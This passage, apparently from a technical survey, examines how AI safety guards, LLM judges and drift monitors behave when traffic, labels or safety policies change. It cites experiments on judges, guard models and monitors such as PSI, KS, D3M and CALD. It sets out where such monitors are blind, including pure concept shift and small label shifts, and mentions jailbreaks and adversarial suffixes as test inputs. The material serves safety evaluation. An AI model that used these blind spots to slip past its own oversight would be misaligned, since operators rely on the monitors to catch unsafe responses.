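This problem is easier to fix than adaptation by users, because the operator can run its old labelled prompts through the updated system. Shire and Kim reset the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of stored harmless prompts. This brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old sensitivity, so the operator also has to rerun its stored harmful prompts before using the correction again. Neither step needs new labels, because the update doesn't change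 which stored prompts are harmful.

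## When the standard for a safe response changes

Suppose 0.5% of turns in the running example ask for a very-low-calorie diet plan. The standard permits these plans, and the model writes one in full 90% of the time. Then the operator forbids them. Users keep sending the same messages and the model keeps giving the same replies, but 450 replies in every 100,000 turns now count as unsafe.

| Per 100,000 turns | Old standard | New standard |
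|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Unsafe responses | 20 | 470 |
| Failure rate among harmful requests | 2% | 31.3% |
| Requests the guard flags | 1,890 | 1,890 |
| Guard's sensitivity | 90% | 60.3% |

The last row assumes that the guard flags 1% of diet requests, as it does with other requests that used to count as harmless.

Both of the operator's claims are now false. The per-request claim held under label shift, but here the failure rate among harmful requests rises to 31% because the model nearly always answers the newly forbidden requests. The inputs, outputs, flag rate and confidence scores do not change, since none of them depends on the label. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives an estimate of 1% for the share of turns that are harmful requests, when the true share is 1.5%. Even a team that checked the flagged requests against the new rule would see little difference,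 because the guard's precision only rises from 47.6% to 47.9%.

A looser standard can also make a claim false. Suppose the operator instead permitted 500 of the 1,000 requests it used to forbid, and the model had refused all 500. The model would still have given 20 unsafe responses, but to 500 harmful requests instead of 1,000, so the failure rate would double to 4%. The per-traffic claim would still hold, because loosening a standard cannot make an acceptable response unsafe.

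### Where new standards come from

Developers can change the standard for a safe response by revising their own rules. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), its safeguards for teenagers call for extra care with topics such as self-harm, romantic role-play, dangerous activities and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. A romantic scene that is acceptable for an adult can therefore be a violation when the user is 15. Some protections already applied to users who gave their age as under 18, and OpenAI describes the update as clarifying how existing principles apply to teenagers.

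OpenAI's move from refusals based on intent to safe completions, described earlier, could change labels in both directions. A general answer to a suspicious question can change from a violation to acceptable, and a detailed answer to an innocent-looking question can change from acceptable to a violation.

A new law can also change the standard. In *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the European Commission announced the start of a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment containing the ban took effect on July 27 and that the ban applied from December 2, so providers had about four months' notice. For a chat service that edits photographs, the ban changes labels only in the EU, and only if the service's own rules did not already forbid such images.

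New facts can change a response's safety label even when nobody rewrites the rule. In 2021 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, retired two old versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, in RFC 8996. A model trained on older pages might still recommend one of them to someone setting up a server. That reply would now break a rule against dangerous security advice, even though the rule's wording is the same. The IETF routinely replaces its documents, and Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) used 48 replacements from its index in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* to test whether LLM judges notice when an answer cites an outdated document.

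### Announced and unannounced changes

When a change is announced, the operator knows its date and wording, so it can relabel just the stored reference data that the change affects. In the diet example, it could search its 100,000 stored turns for diet requests, find 500, and have reviewers check only those replies against the new rule. They would find 450 violations, and adding the 20 old ones gives the correct total of 470. But the search must be thorough, because finding only 80% of the diet requests would give a total of 380.

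A change in the standard can also change an older model's score. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) charts how well successive models comply with the Spec. OpenAI believes the upward trend mostly reflects real improvement, but attributes a small part of it to measuring older models against newer policies.

Announcing a rule doesn't change the model. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour and acknowledges that training may lag behind updates. Anyone who judges the model by the new text during that gap is applying a new standard to an old model, as in the diet example.

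Outsiders may also be unaware of a change that the developer knows about. The Model Spec does not include every internal policy distinction, so a customer relying on a published failure rate might never learn that an unpublished distinction had changed. Operators are often not told when relevant facts change. For example, a product recall can make a stock answer dangerous, and the operator may not find out until a user complains or a reviewer with current knowledge reads the reply.

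The standards can also differ from the start. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers compared safety benchmarks with a policy based on rules from OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium, and had to reverse some labels. The paper notes that this doesn't mean the original labels were wrong, since each benchmark has its own definition of harm. An operator that uses a benchmark is therefore also using its definition.

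### Why a frozen judge misses the change

Automatic judges can label fresh traffic with little effort, but a judge with fixed instructions keeps applying the old standard. Under that standard, the judge from earlier catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones. It flags about 118 responses per 100,000 turns both before and after the ban on diet plans. Of the 470 responses that are now unsafe, it catches about 18, so its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 4%.

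Checking a forecast against later results doesn't expose the error if the same judge labels the responses used for both. Suppose the operator uses deployment simulation to forecast 20 unsafe responses per 100,000 turns. After release, the operator corrects the judge's count for the judge's error rates and again gets 20. The forecast appears exact, but the true rate is 470 per 100,000.

Old human labels can have the same weakness. A provider may also update the model behind a judge without announcing it, so *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples, called anchors. Changes in the product cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. With 200 anchors, the method detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs on assistant responses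 and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries.

But the anchors' labels are frozen too. If the standard changes and the judge does not, the gap stays the same and the method raises no alarm. If the operator gives the judge the new rules, the gap can widen and the method may flag the judge as faulty, even though the error is now in the anchors' labels. Li acknowledges that the method assumes the human labels are still valid, and that the anchors need a periodic refresh if the standard drifts. A refresh can still miss a narrow change. If the chat service had drawn 200 anchors at random from its traffic, only about one would be a diet request.

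Replacing a judge with a newer one does not ensure that it will apply the new standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a replacement as a change of measuring instrument and finds that newer judges do not always shift scores in the same direction. The paper recommends testing the new judge on frozen examples before using it. This test shows whether the old and new scores are comparable, but not whether either judge applies the current rules.

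### Giving the judge new instructions

An operator can instead rewrite the judge's instructions, but the judge may not follow them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by asking 13 models to grade answers to factual questions against a supplied reference answer, then replacing the reference with a wrong one. The models should then have passed answers that matched the new reference and failed those that matched the old one.

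When the reference answers to science questions were replaced with randomly chosen ones, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by marking every answer correct. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. In a separate test, the drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own knowledge. This suggests the judges understood the task but tended to rely on their own knowledge over the reference. More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

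Some of the random replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who had never played football as the best goalkeeper. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o scored 77.1%. A revised policy or new medical advice is more like a plausible replacement, so the larger drop with random replacements probably overstates the difficulty.

Shah and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which judges trusted a source they should have questioned. Each judge saw an answer and the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. In some runs it also saw a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. The researchers had deleted half the links from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as still in force.

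| Judge | Outdated answers caught without the record | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated answer, but a simple lookup would have done the same. They caught fewer when the record was incomplete. Warning them that it was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. The warning also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

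Shah and colleagues compare the study by Lee, Hwang and colleagues with earlier ones in which models followed misleading information. They conclude that how far a model follows such information depends on the task and on the form of the information. An operator therefore cannot assume that a judge will apply a rule just because the rule is in its prompt. The operator has to test the judge on examples that people have labelled under the new standard.

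### Experiments with changed policies

Guard models have a similar problem. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 public posts from the social network RedNote. Twenty expert moderators sorted them into four risk levels by how much they stirred up hostility between men and women. To simulate a policy change, the researchers then introduced four exemptions, including exemptions for posts that only gave legal information or discussed a single individual. The exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts without changing their content.

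The table gives average precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) across the four risk levels.

| Method | Precision and recall before | Precision and recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Model prompted with the policy, no examples | 49.8%, 49.8% | 45.9%, 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by about as much as one would expect if it had barely adapted to the new policy. The exemptions changed a fifth of the labels. A guard model that had classified 77% of posts correctly and did not change any of its classifications would lose about 15 percentage points, minus any gain from old mistakes that became correct under the new policy.

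CaseLaw, the researchers' system, keeps a library of labelled posts. For each new post, it retrieves the 16 most similar posts and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected posts and change their labels, while the models stay the same.

The system's stability depends on people relabelling cases. If the exemptions affected the library in the same proportion as the whole dataset, about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases needed new labels. The experiment is good evidence that relabelling works, but not that a guard can adapt without it. It also covers only one simulated change, which made the policy more lenient.

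*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the strictness of the standard. Human annotators, with help from a language model, sorted 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs into five levels of severity. The strict standard counted only benign items as safe, while the loose one also included items of low and moderate severity. The researchers retuned each open guard's threshold for each standard, but Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose standard than under the strict one. GPT-5 received written rules for each standard, and its worst result was more than 8% below its best.

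Some of this drop comes from the lower base rate of unsafe items. Benign items make up half of the dataset and the other four levels are equally common, so moving from the strict to the loose standard cuts the share of unsafe items from 50% to 25%. F1 combines precision and recall, and precision falls when unsafe items become rarer. For a guard with 90% sensitivity and specificity under both standards, F1 would fall from 90% to 82%. This effect could account for much of GPT-5's drop, but not all of Qwen3Guard's.

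Some guards take the policy as input along with the content they check, so they should be easy to update. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that an unsafe example broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers listed the same rules in a different order. These results suggest that it relied partly on general ideas of harm and on the layout of the prompt.

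### The same image under different rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested image guards on 2,000 cases that combine 265 images with different policies. For example, one policy permits nudity in medical education and another forbids it everywhere. All but three of the images are acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others.

Ordinary accuracy can hide whether a guard applies the rules, so the researchers devised a Policy Shift Score. It uses pairs of cases with the same image and risk category but opposite correct verdicts, and counts a pair only if the guard gets both right. A guard that ignores the rules and gives both cases the same verdict scores 0%, while one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

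| Guard | F1, policies like those in PolicyShiftGuard's training | F1, new policies | Average Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6% | 54.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0% | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8% | 67.0% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on the familiar policies but almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. It has by far the best Policy Shift Score, but its F1 falls by almost 20 points on new policies.

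PolicyShiftGuard's decline on the new policies is more likely due to unfamiliar rules than to harder cases. The two groups of policies come with different images, but Gemini and human testers both did better on the new cases, with human accuracy rising from 88% to 90%. PolicyShiftGuard's score of 67.0% is a useful indication of how far a specialised guard can generalise when it sees the text of a rule but has no labelled examples of its use.

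### Is concept shift only a missing variable?

One could object that concept shift is not a separate problem. Diet plans became unsafe because the policy changed, so the policy should have been part of the input all along. Write $c$ for whatever the log leaves out, such as the policy text or the user's age. Then

$$p(u=1\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(u=1\mid x,c).$$

If $p(u=1\mid x,c)$ stays the same, the change must come from $p(c\mid x)$. That is a covariate shift in the larger input $(x,c)$, and the operator can try importance weighting.

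The mathematics is correct and consistent with Tasche's result about incomplete inputs. But importance weighting also requires the support condition, and adding a variable doesn't guarantee it.

Logging the user's age can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift, which reweighting can correct. Suppose that 2,000 of every 100,000 turns ask for romantic role-play. The standard forbids it for users under 18, and the model plays along 30% of the time regardless of age. If minors send 10% of these requests, there are $2{,}000\times 0.10\times 0.30=60$ unsafe responses. If their share rises to 25%, there are 150. Without ages in the log, this is a concept shift, because the chance that such a request gets an unsafe response has risen from 3% to 7.5%. With ages, it is a covariate shift. Each reference case from a minor gets a weight of $0.25/0.10=2.5$, so the reweighted count of unsafe responses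 is $60\times 2.5=150$.

The operator can do this calculation without new labels, but it needs ages in both the reference and deployment logs, and cases from both age groups labelled under the current rules.

Services often have to guess a user's age. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was rolling out a model to predict whether an account belongs to a minor, with the under-18 experience as the default when the prediction is uncertain. The log contains the variable needed for a safety claim about accounts classified as under 18, but not for a claim about users who are actually under 18, because it lacks the true age of minors whom the system classifies as adults. The number of such minors can change unnoticed.

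A new policy is harder to handle. In the diet example, every reference turn carries the old policy text and every deployment turn carries the new one, so no reference case matches the new traffic and all the weights are zero. The operator could ignore a date in the system prompt when computing the weights, but it can't ignore the policy, because the policy is why the labels differ. Including the policy text is useful because it reveals the lack of relevant data, but it doesn't provide the new failure rate.

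The operator can sometimes label data under a new policy without human reviewers if the policy is an exact rule about recorded facts. To label their data, Song and colleagues had three AI models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and a program applied each policy to the majority's answers. Applying a new policy to the same images only requires running the program again, provided the models recorded the facts that policy depends on. A program could apply a rule against diet plans below a certain number of calories in this way, but OpenAI's test of whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm requires judgment.

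The policy text doesn't help when the facts change but the text stays the same, as with the retired versions of TLS. The operator would have to add the date and a complete record of what was true as of that date. The judges in Shah and colleagues' experiment had the date but an incomplete record, and they performed worse as a result.

| Missing variable | Can the operator reweight its old results? | Labels it still needs |
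|---|---|---|
| User's age, now in both logs | Yes, if both age groups occur in the reference data | None, if the existing labels follow the current rules |
| User's age, still unknown | No | A labelled sample of users whose ages the operator has verified |
| New policy that is an exact rule | Only after relabelling | None from people, if the log contains the facts the rule uses |
| New policy that requires judgment | Only after relabelling | Human labels for the stored cases it affects |
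| New fact that the operator has not noticed | No | Labels from reviewers with current knowledge |

### Bounds for variables nobody recorded

If a variable is missing and the operator cannot add it, it may still be able to limit the size of the error. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound for this. They assume that covariate shift and the support condition both hold once the input includes the hidden variables. The error from leaving them out is then at most

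$$\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

From the available data, we can calculate $\sigma$, which measures how much the failures vary around what the recorded inputs predict, and $\nu$, which measures how large and uneven the weights are. The other three quantities depend on the hidden variables. $C_Y$ is how much of the remaining variation in failures the hidden variables would explain, $C_D$ is how much variation they would add to the weights, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two effects.

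In the role-play example without ages, the old failure rate is 3%, $\sigma$ is about 0.171 and $\nu$ is 1. The hidden quantities are $C_Y\approx 0.53$, $C_D=0.5$ and $\rho=1$. The bound is therefore 4.5 percentage points, so the worst case is 7.5%, exactly the new rate. But an operator without ages cannot know the hidden values. If it assumed that their product was half as large, it would report a worst case of 5.25%, which is below the new rate.

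The bound also does not apply to the diet example, because no reference case has the new policy. The support condition therefore fails, and no finite $C_D$ exists.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1 with competition mathematics problems and altered versions of them. A standard adjustment for distribution shift overestimated the model's performance on the altered problems. The error was larger when the alterations changed a problem's logic than when they changed only surface details such as the numbers. As the researchers assumed stronger hidden variables, the worst-case estimate eventually reached the true performance. They used labels for the altered problems to find that point, but an operator with such labels could calculate the failure rate directly.

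When those labels are unavailable, Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a recorded variable and measuring its effect. The chat service could ignore the language of each message, see how much its estimate changes, and assume that the unrecorded variables have about as large an effect. This gives a plausible range but no guarantee, because an unrecorded variable may matter more than language.

The right value can also differ greatly between datasets. When Lin and colleagues trained models to do well in the worst case, the best assumed value of $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$ was about 0.06 for detecting hate speech and about 0.8 for rating the emotional tone of sentences. Raising the assumed value eventually made performance worse.

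## What monitors detected in experiments

A monitor can detect that traffic has changed, help decide whether the change is harmful, or estimate the new failure rate. Importance weighting and the Rogan-Gladen correction estimate the new rate. Drift monitors raise an alarm when recent data stop resembling reference data. They don't estimate a failure rate, and most don't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

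Measuring how much traffic has changed is easy to confuse with judging how serious the change is, but a large change can be harmless and a small one serious. Suppose the operator of a chat service monitors the share of messages that are not in English.

| Change | Messages not in English | Unsafe responses per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20 |
| All users write slightly more often in other languages | 10.5% | 20.5 |
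| Only senders of harmful requests switch, from 10% to 40% | 10.3% | 50 |
| The operator bans diet plans | 10% | 470 |

A statistical test comparing two samples of 100,000 turns would very probably detect the rise to 10.5%, which is almost four standard errors, although it adds only half an unsafe response. The rise to 10.3% is smaller but more than doubles the unsafe responses, and the ban doesn't change the traffic. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a real example from supply-chain models, where every test for a change was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

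### Injecting one shift at a time

Researchers can test which shifts a monitor responds to by introducing one kind of change at a time into real data. Oleg Solozobov, who wrote the paper on risk decision systems, did this with 1.37 million loans that Lending Club, a lender, issued between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict which borrowers would default. For each later year, four monitors tracked the borrowers' recorded features and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence, without using records of who had defaulted.

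Two of the monitors used the population stability index (PSI), a common measure in banking. It divides the data into bins and compares the share of reference data in each bin, $r_b$, with the share of new data, $d_b$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_b(d_b-r_b)\ln\frac{d_b}{r_b}.$$

Solozobov's monitors raised an alarm when the population stability index (PSI) exceeded 0.25. For the chat service, a rise in non-English messages from 10% to 40% would give a PSI of 0.54. If only the senders of harmful requests switched languages, the PSI would be 0.0001, too low to trigger the alarm.

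Solozobov created three altered versions of the loan data. One added random noise to three features, including income. Another added exactly the same noise and also reversed some of the default labels. The last reversed labels and left the features alone, which is a pure concept shift. These are the results for 2013:

| Change to the 2013 loans | PSI of features | PSI of scores | Uncertainty (entropy) |
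|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.890 | 1.029 | 0.765 |
| Noise in features | 1.944 | 1.211 | 0.736 |
| Same noise, 20% of labels reversed | 1.944 | 1.211 | 0.736 |
| 25% of labels reversed, no noise | 1.890 | 1.029 | 0.765 |

Reversing the labels changed nothing in any of the ten years, with or without the noise. This was guaranteed because the monitors never read the labels. The result confirms that no labels leaked into the monitors through a software error, but it isn't independent evidence for the proof that a pure concept shift is invisible.

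For the original loans, all four monitors were above their thresholds from 2012 onwards, before Solozobov added any noise, because the borrowers had changed so much since 2008. The combined alarm was therefore already at its maximum in those years, and the noise raised it only in 2011. The natural changes in individual measures could also be larger than the injected ones. For example, the PSI of the scores rose by 0.54 from 2012 to 2013 without any noise, and the noise added 0.18.

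Solozobov could isolate that 0.18 by subtracting the figure for the unaltered loans, but an operator has no unaltered copy of its traffic. The experiment also kept the 2008 model for the whole decade, which Solozobov describes as a stress test. Alarms should be less constant if the model and reference period are updated regularly. Solozobov also acknowledges that the noise isn't a pure covariate shift. If recorded income becomes less accurate while repayment stays the same, it predicts default less well, so $p(y\mid x)$ changes too.

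*When to Trust a PFN* separates label shift from concept shift. It studies tabular foundation models, which classify the rows of a table from labelled examples without further training. The paper's monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a small labelled sample of reference data while contradicting the model's original answers on a batch of new data. If the new batch resembles the reference data, these two goals conflict and performance on the labelled sample suffers. If the batch is different, the model can meet both goals more easily, so unusually good performance on the labelled sample triggers the alarm.

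The researchers created the label shift by changing only the share of each class, and the concept shift by permuting the labels. The table gives the AUROC for telling a shifted batch from an ordinary one in seven of the ten datasets. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | No shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Fall in accuracy under concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 64.9 points |
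| Credit default | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 66.5 points |
| Bird photographs | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98.2 points |
| Bank marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 82.7 points |
| Hospital readmission | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 77.3 points |
| Forest cover | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87.2 points |
| Heart disease | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52.2 points |

In nine of the ten datasets, concept shift changed the AUROC by at most 0.03, even though it severely reduced the model's accuracy. The exception was forest cover, where the sampling procedure also slightly changed the inputs and CALD detected that change. The heart disease result is hard to interpret because the AUROC was already 0.88 without a shift.

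CALD detected label shift well in seven datasets but missed it in bank marketing and hospital readmission, where the classes have such similar inputs that changing their shares barely changes the overall mix of inputs. CALD responded strongly to label shifts even though they had little effect on the classifier's accuracy, and it missed other changes that ruined accuracy. Label shift can still matter greatly for a per-traffic claim, as it did when harmful requests to the chat service tripled.

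Neither study is about language models. The failure to detect a pure concept shift applies to them too, because the proof holds for any fixed system. Detection of label shift should also depend on how different the classes look, since a monitor of inputs can respond only to a change in the inputs. The detection rates do not transfer to language models, because they come from tabular data and image features, and the injected shifts were extreme.

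### A benchmark of safety classifiers

Leong, whose work on importance weights appeared earlier, also tested drift detection on safety classifiers. The monitor compares the guard's latest scores with its first ones using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic,

$$D=\max_s\left|F_{\text{recent}}(s)-F_{\text{ref}}(s)\right|,$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests, versions in Singlish, harmful passages placed in long texts, public jailbreaks, or harmful prompts with an automatically generated suffix. With four classifiers, five shifts, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions, there were 800 tests.

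Leong counted a detection as valid if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. By this standard the monitor succeeded in 694 tests, or 86.8%. The other 106 failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts, so the success rate mostly measures how well the monitor avoided false alarms. It raised an alarm before the shift began in 68 tests and on the unshifted stream in 45, with seven tests in both groups.

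With a window of 100 scores, the valid alarms came after an average of about 40 shifted prompts. The delay depended on the combination of guard and shift. Using Llama Guard's scores, the monitor detected the suffixes after 28 prompts and the Singlish after 94. With the fine-tuned DeBERTa guard, it took 37 prompts for the suffixes and 32 for the Singlish. An operator therefore can't assume a delay measured with one guard will apply to another.

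Leong warns that these figures do not show whether a monitor can detect falling accuracy. The benchmark mixed covariate shift with label shift, as the tests of importance weights did, because the share of harmful requests jumped from zero to nearly 100% while the wording and style also changed. It also did not measure whether the guards made more mistakes.

An alarm may have little to do with harm, as a flaw in the long texts shows. The software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples and left only harmless filler. The monitor still detected this shift after an average of 25 to 47 prompts, depending on the guard. In addition, some of the supposed paraphrases and Singlish versions were refusals by the model asked to write them.

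Real increases in harmful requests are usually much smaller than the jump in the benchmark. Under label shift, the distributions of the guard's scores before and after differ by

$$F_{\text{dep}}(s)-F_{\text{ref}}(s)=(\pi_{\text{dep}}-\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big[F(s\mid h=1)-F(s\mid h=0)\big].$$

If harmful requests rise from 1% to 3% of turns, the difference can never exceed 0.02, far below the alarm threshold of 0.29 in one of Leong's tests with a window of 100. The same rise is easier to detect by counting guard flags over a longer period. Flags would go from 1.89% to 3.67% of turns, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 460 turns to detect this increase 80% of the time.

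Leong also simulated small, persistent shifts. The KS monitor detected them 80% of the time once shifted prompts made up about 20% of the stream. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with 4% shifted prompts, but took about 930 prompts. Its reliability on varied traffic remains unclear. In one experiment with a mixture of harmless prompts, CUSUM raised a false alarm on every stream, but a separate run of nominally the same experiment produced false alarms 6.6% of the time.

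False alarms were also a problem for the KS monitor. On 500-prompt streams with no shift, its false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9.5% across the four guards. A service with 100,000 turns a day that split its traffic into 200 such streams would therefore get between 4 and 19 false alarms daily. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from safety datasets, assistant chats, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate for the DeBERTa guard rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

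Even this false-alarm rate may underestimate the rate on real traffic, because Leong first removed harmless prompts that the guard had scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample reduced the false-alarm rate to 2.6%. Operators can do the same with their own traffic, but if a harmful shift has already begun when they collect the sample, the monitor will treat the shifted traffic as normal.

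### Deciding whether a change is harmful

When a guard and the standard both stay the same, its accuracy depends on how much traffic falls among the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose the standard fixes one correct label for each input, and call the set of wrongly classified inputs $M$. The change in the guard's error rate is then

$$p_{\text{dep}}(M)-p_{\text{ref}}(M).$$

An operator without labels can see where traffic has moved but not which new inputs belong to $M$. The operator can approximate $M$ by looking for inputs on which several models that all fit the reference data disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong.

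Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. Its classifier has many possible versions of its last layer, each drawn from a probability distribution learned from the training data. D3M gives a batch of new inputs to a sample of these versions and records how often each contradicts the main classifier. The largest disagreement rate is

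$$\phi=\max_k\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\big],$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the main classifier's answer to input $i$, $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the answer from version $k$, and $m$ is the batch size. D3M raises an alarm if $\phi$ is higher than in, say, 90% of reference batches.

The table shows how often D3M and two other methods detected shifts known to reduce accuracy. Detectron also measures disagreement, but it has to retrain models on the original training data during monitoring. Black box shift detection compares the classifier's outputs before and after the shift.

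| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Black box, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 96% | 87% |

These are good results for so few unlabelled inputs, although the detection rate for heart patients varied greatly between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then monitored it on later patients. The patients changed but the model's performance barely fell, and D3M's alarm rate correctly stayed low. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell clearly and D3M raised the alarm.

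D3M assumes that the labelling rule stays the same. If the chat service bans diet plans, every version of its guard answers as before, so their disagreement doesn't change. D3M also needs a good starting classifier. If the classifier is poor, other models with similar accuracy may already disagree with it so often on reference data that a harmful shift doesn't raise the maximum disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case D3M can remain unlikely to detect the shift, no matter how much data it has.

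The D3M proof that greater disagreement implies lower accuracy relies on a condition that no real shift can meet. It requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ limits how much the share of any set of inputs can change, and $\epsilon$ is the classifier's original error rate. But the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can't rise by more than $\kappa$. The converse does hold under the paper's assumptions, so if accuracy has fallen, at least one model that fits the old data must disagree more than before. The hospital experiment is the best evidence that D3M ignores harmless changes.

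CALD gave more mixed results on 14 shifts already present in the datasets. With a model called TabICL, it raised an alarm on at least 99% of batches for six of the seven harmful shifts, but also on almost every batch for two of the seven harmless ones. The researchers had also chosen a training setting for each dataset using known shifted data, which an operator wouldn't have.

In another experiment, the monitor raised an alarm only if the model's confidence had also fallen. It then raised no alarm for 83% of harmless batches, up from 50%, while its detection rate for harmful batches fell only from 80% to 77%. However, this monitor could miss harmful batches if the model stays confident when its accuracy falls.

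### Monitoring the riskiest traffic

A monitor can also focus on the traffic where harm is most likely. In the running example, when senders of harmful requests switch languages, the non-English share of all messages rises by only 0.3 percentage points. But if the guard works equally well in all languages, the non-English share of flagged messages rises from 10% to 24%, which the operator can easily notice without new labels.

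In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to moderating toxic comments. Their system combines five kinds of monitor. One compares short sequences of characters to detect general changes in text. The others track attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, its estimates of toxicity, and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. An alarm from any monitor triggers a small classifier update that concentrates on missed toxic comments, wrongly flagged harmless ones, and uncertain cases.

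Xin and colleagues report that the specialised monitors detected risks that the general text monitor missed. After the update, the classifier caught 87.8% of toxic comments in later Civil Comments data, up from 84.5%. On DynaHate, a collection of difficult hate-speech examples, it caught 85.2%, up from 71.1%.

In the experiments, the monitor for missed toxic comments used the true labels, the identity monitor used existing annotations of the comments, and the update used true labels to choose its examples. The higher detection rates are therefore mainly evidence that retraining on well-chosen labelled examples helps. The results do not show that the whole system works without labels. For live use, the researchers suggest replacing immediate labels with delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of high-risk words.

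The monitors for text, uncertainty and estimated toxicity work without labels, but the last two depend on the classifier reacting to unfamiliar harm. If it confidently classifies a new coded insult as harmless, its uncertainty and toxicity estimate may both fall. Raising an alarm whenever any monitor crosses its threshold also adds false alarms. DriftGuard has seven thresholds, and if each had an independent false-alarm rate of 5%, at least one would trigger a false alarm in about 30% of ordinary batches.

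### A large shift that a test with labels misses

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that even a test that uses true labels can miss a dramatic shift. The paper studies conformal test martingales, which score how typical each new input-outcome pair is. These tests convert the scores into ranks, which should be spread evenly if nothing has changed, and place imaginary bets against an even spread. If the winnings become very large, the tests signal that the data have changed.

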